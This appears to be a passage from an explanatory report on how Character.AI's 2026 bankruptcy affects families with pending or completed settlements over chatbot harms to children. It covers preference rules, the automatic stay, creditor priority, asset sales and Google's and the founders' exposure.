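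A family that the company paid well before filing for bankruptcy should be able to keep the money. But the company can sometimes recover what it paid a creditor in the 90 days before filing, if it was already insolvent and the payment gave that creditor more than a liquidation would have. This rule is meant to stop a failing company from favouring some creditors over others.

Character.AI's 90-day period began on 14 July 2026. Garcia's deadline to complete her settlement had passed in April, so any payment made to her soon afterwards would be safe. T.S.'s family is more exposed because their agreement was apparently still awaiting a judge's approval on 31 July. If Character.AI paid them after approval and before it filed, the payment fell within the 90 days.

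The family would have defences. The law protects some payments made to a creditor who gives up something of value at the same time, though courts disagree about whether giving up a lawsuit counts. The rules for recovering payments also generally apply only to the bankrupt company's own property, so money from Google or an insurer should be safe. Suing the parents of an injured child for a refund would also be unattractive, even to creditors who were owed a lot.

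A family still waiting for Character.AI's money is in a worse position. As soon as the company filed for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stopped creditors from suing it or collecting debts. The family would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy and would probably rank as an unsecured creditor, with no right to any particular asset. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' and bankers' fees, come first. Unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to their claims.

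The company may not have enough money to pay everyone in full. Even if Disney pays its whole $20 million in cash, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million, against debts of more than $50 million. If the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would have lost roughly another $20 million between the filing and the end of December. This is a rough estimate, because the company may have had cash in reserve or reduced its losses further, and the non-cash part of the winning bid might reduce its debts.

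A signed settlement that no judge had approved would be even harder to resolve in bankruptcy. The company would probably need the bankruptcy judge's permission to complete it, and other creditors could object to the amount. If the agreement fell through, the child would again have only an unproven injury claim, which the bankruptcy court could not try because federal law sends personal injury and wrongful-death claims to a district court.

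The family could not expect to collect from the app's new owner either. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Claims over what characters wrote in 2023 would normally remain against the old company and the money from the sale. Families who sued later and have not settled, possibly including the one in Virginia, face the same obstacle and have no agreed sum to claim.

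Google is not bankrupt, and the automatic stay does not normally protect a bankrupt company's co-defendants, so Google still has to make any fixed payment it promised a family. If the defendants jointly promised a single sum, the family might be able to collect all of it from Google, but Google would not have to cover Character.AI's share if each defendant promised only its own. A family that had already released Google in a binding agreement could not sue it again just because Character.AI failed to pay.

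The position of B.R., T.S. and Nina also depends on whether a judge approved their settlements. If not, their claims against Google may still be open, and their lawyers could ask the district courts to approve a settlement with Google alone or let the cases resume. Google or Character.AI could ask the bankruptcy judge to extend the stay to Google. Judges sometimes do this when the bankrupt company would end up paying for a lawsuit against someone else, for example because it had promised to cover that party's legal costs.

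The founders could make the same request, and their request might be stronger because companies often promise to cover their officers' legal costs. De Freitas and Shazeer both worked at Google when they settled, but Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The move does not change what he personally owes. The bankruptcy is also unlikely to permanently release him, De Freitas or Google from the families' claims. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, a 2024 case about the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release such claims against parties that are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimants consent.
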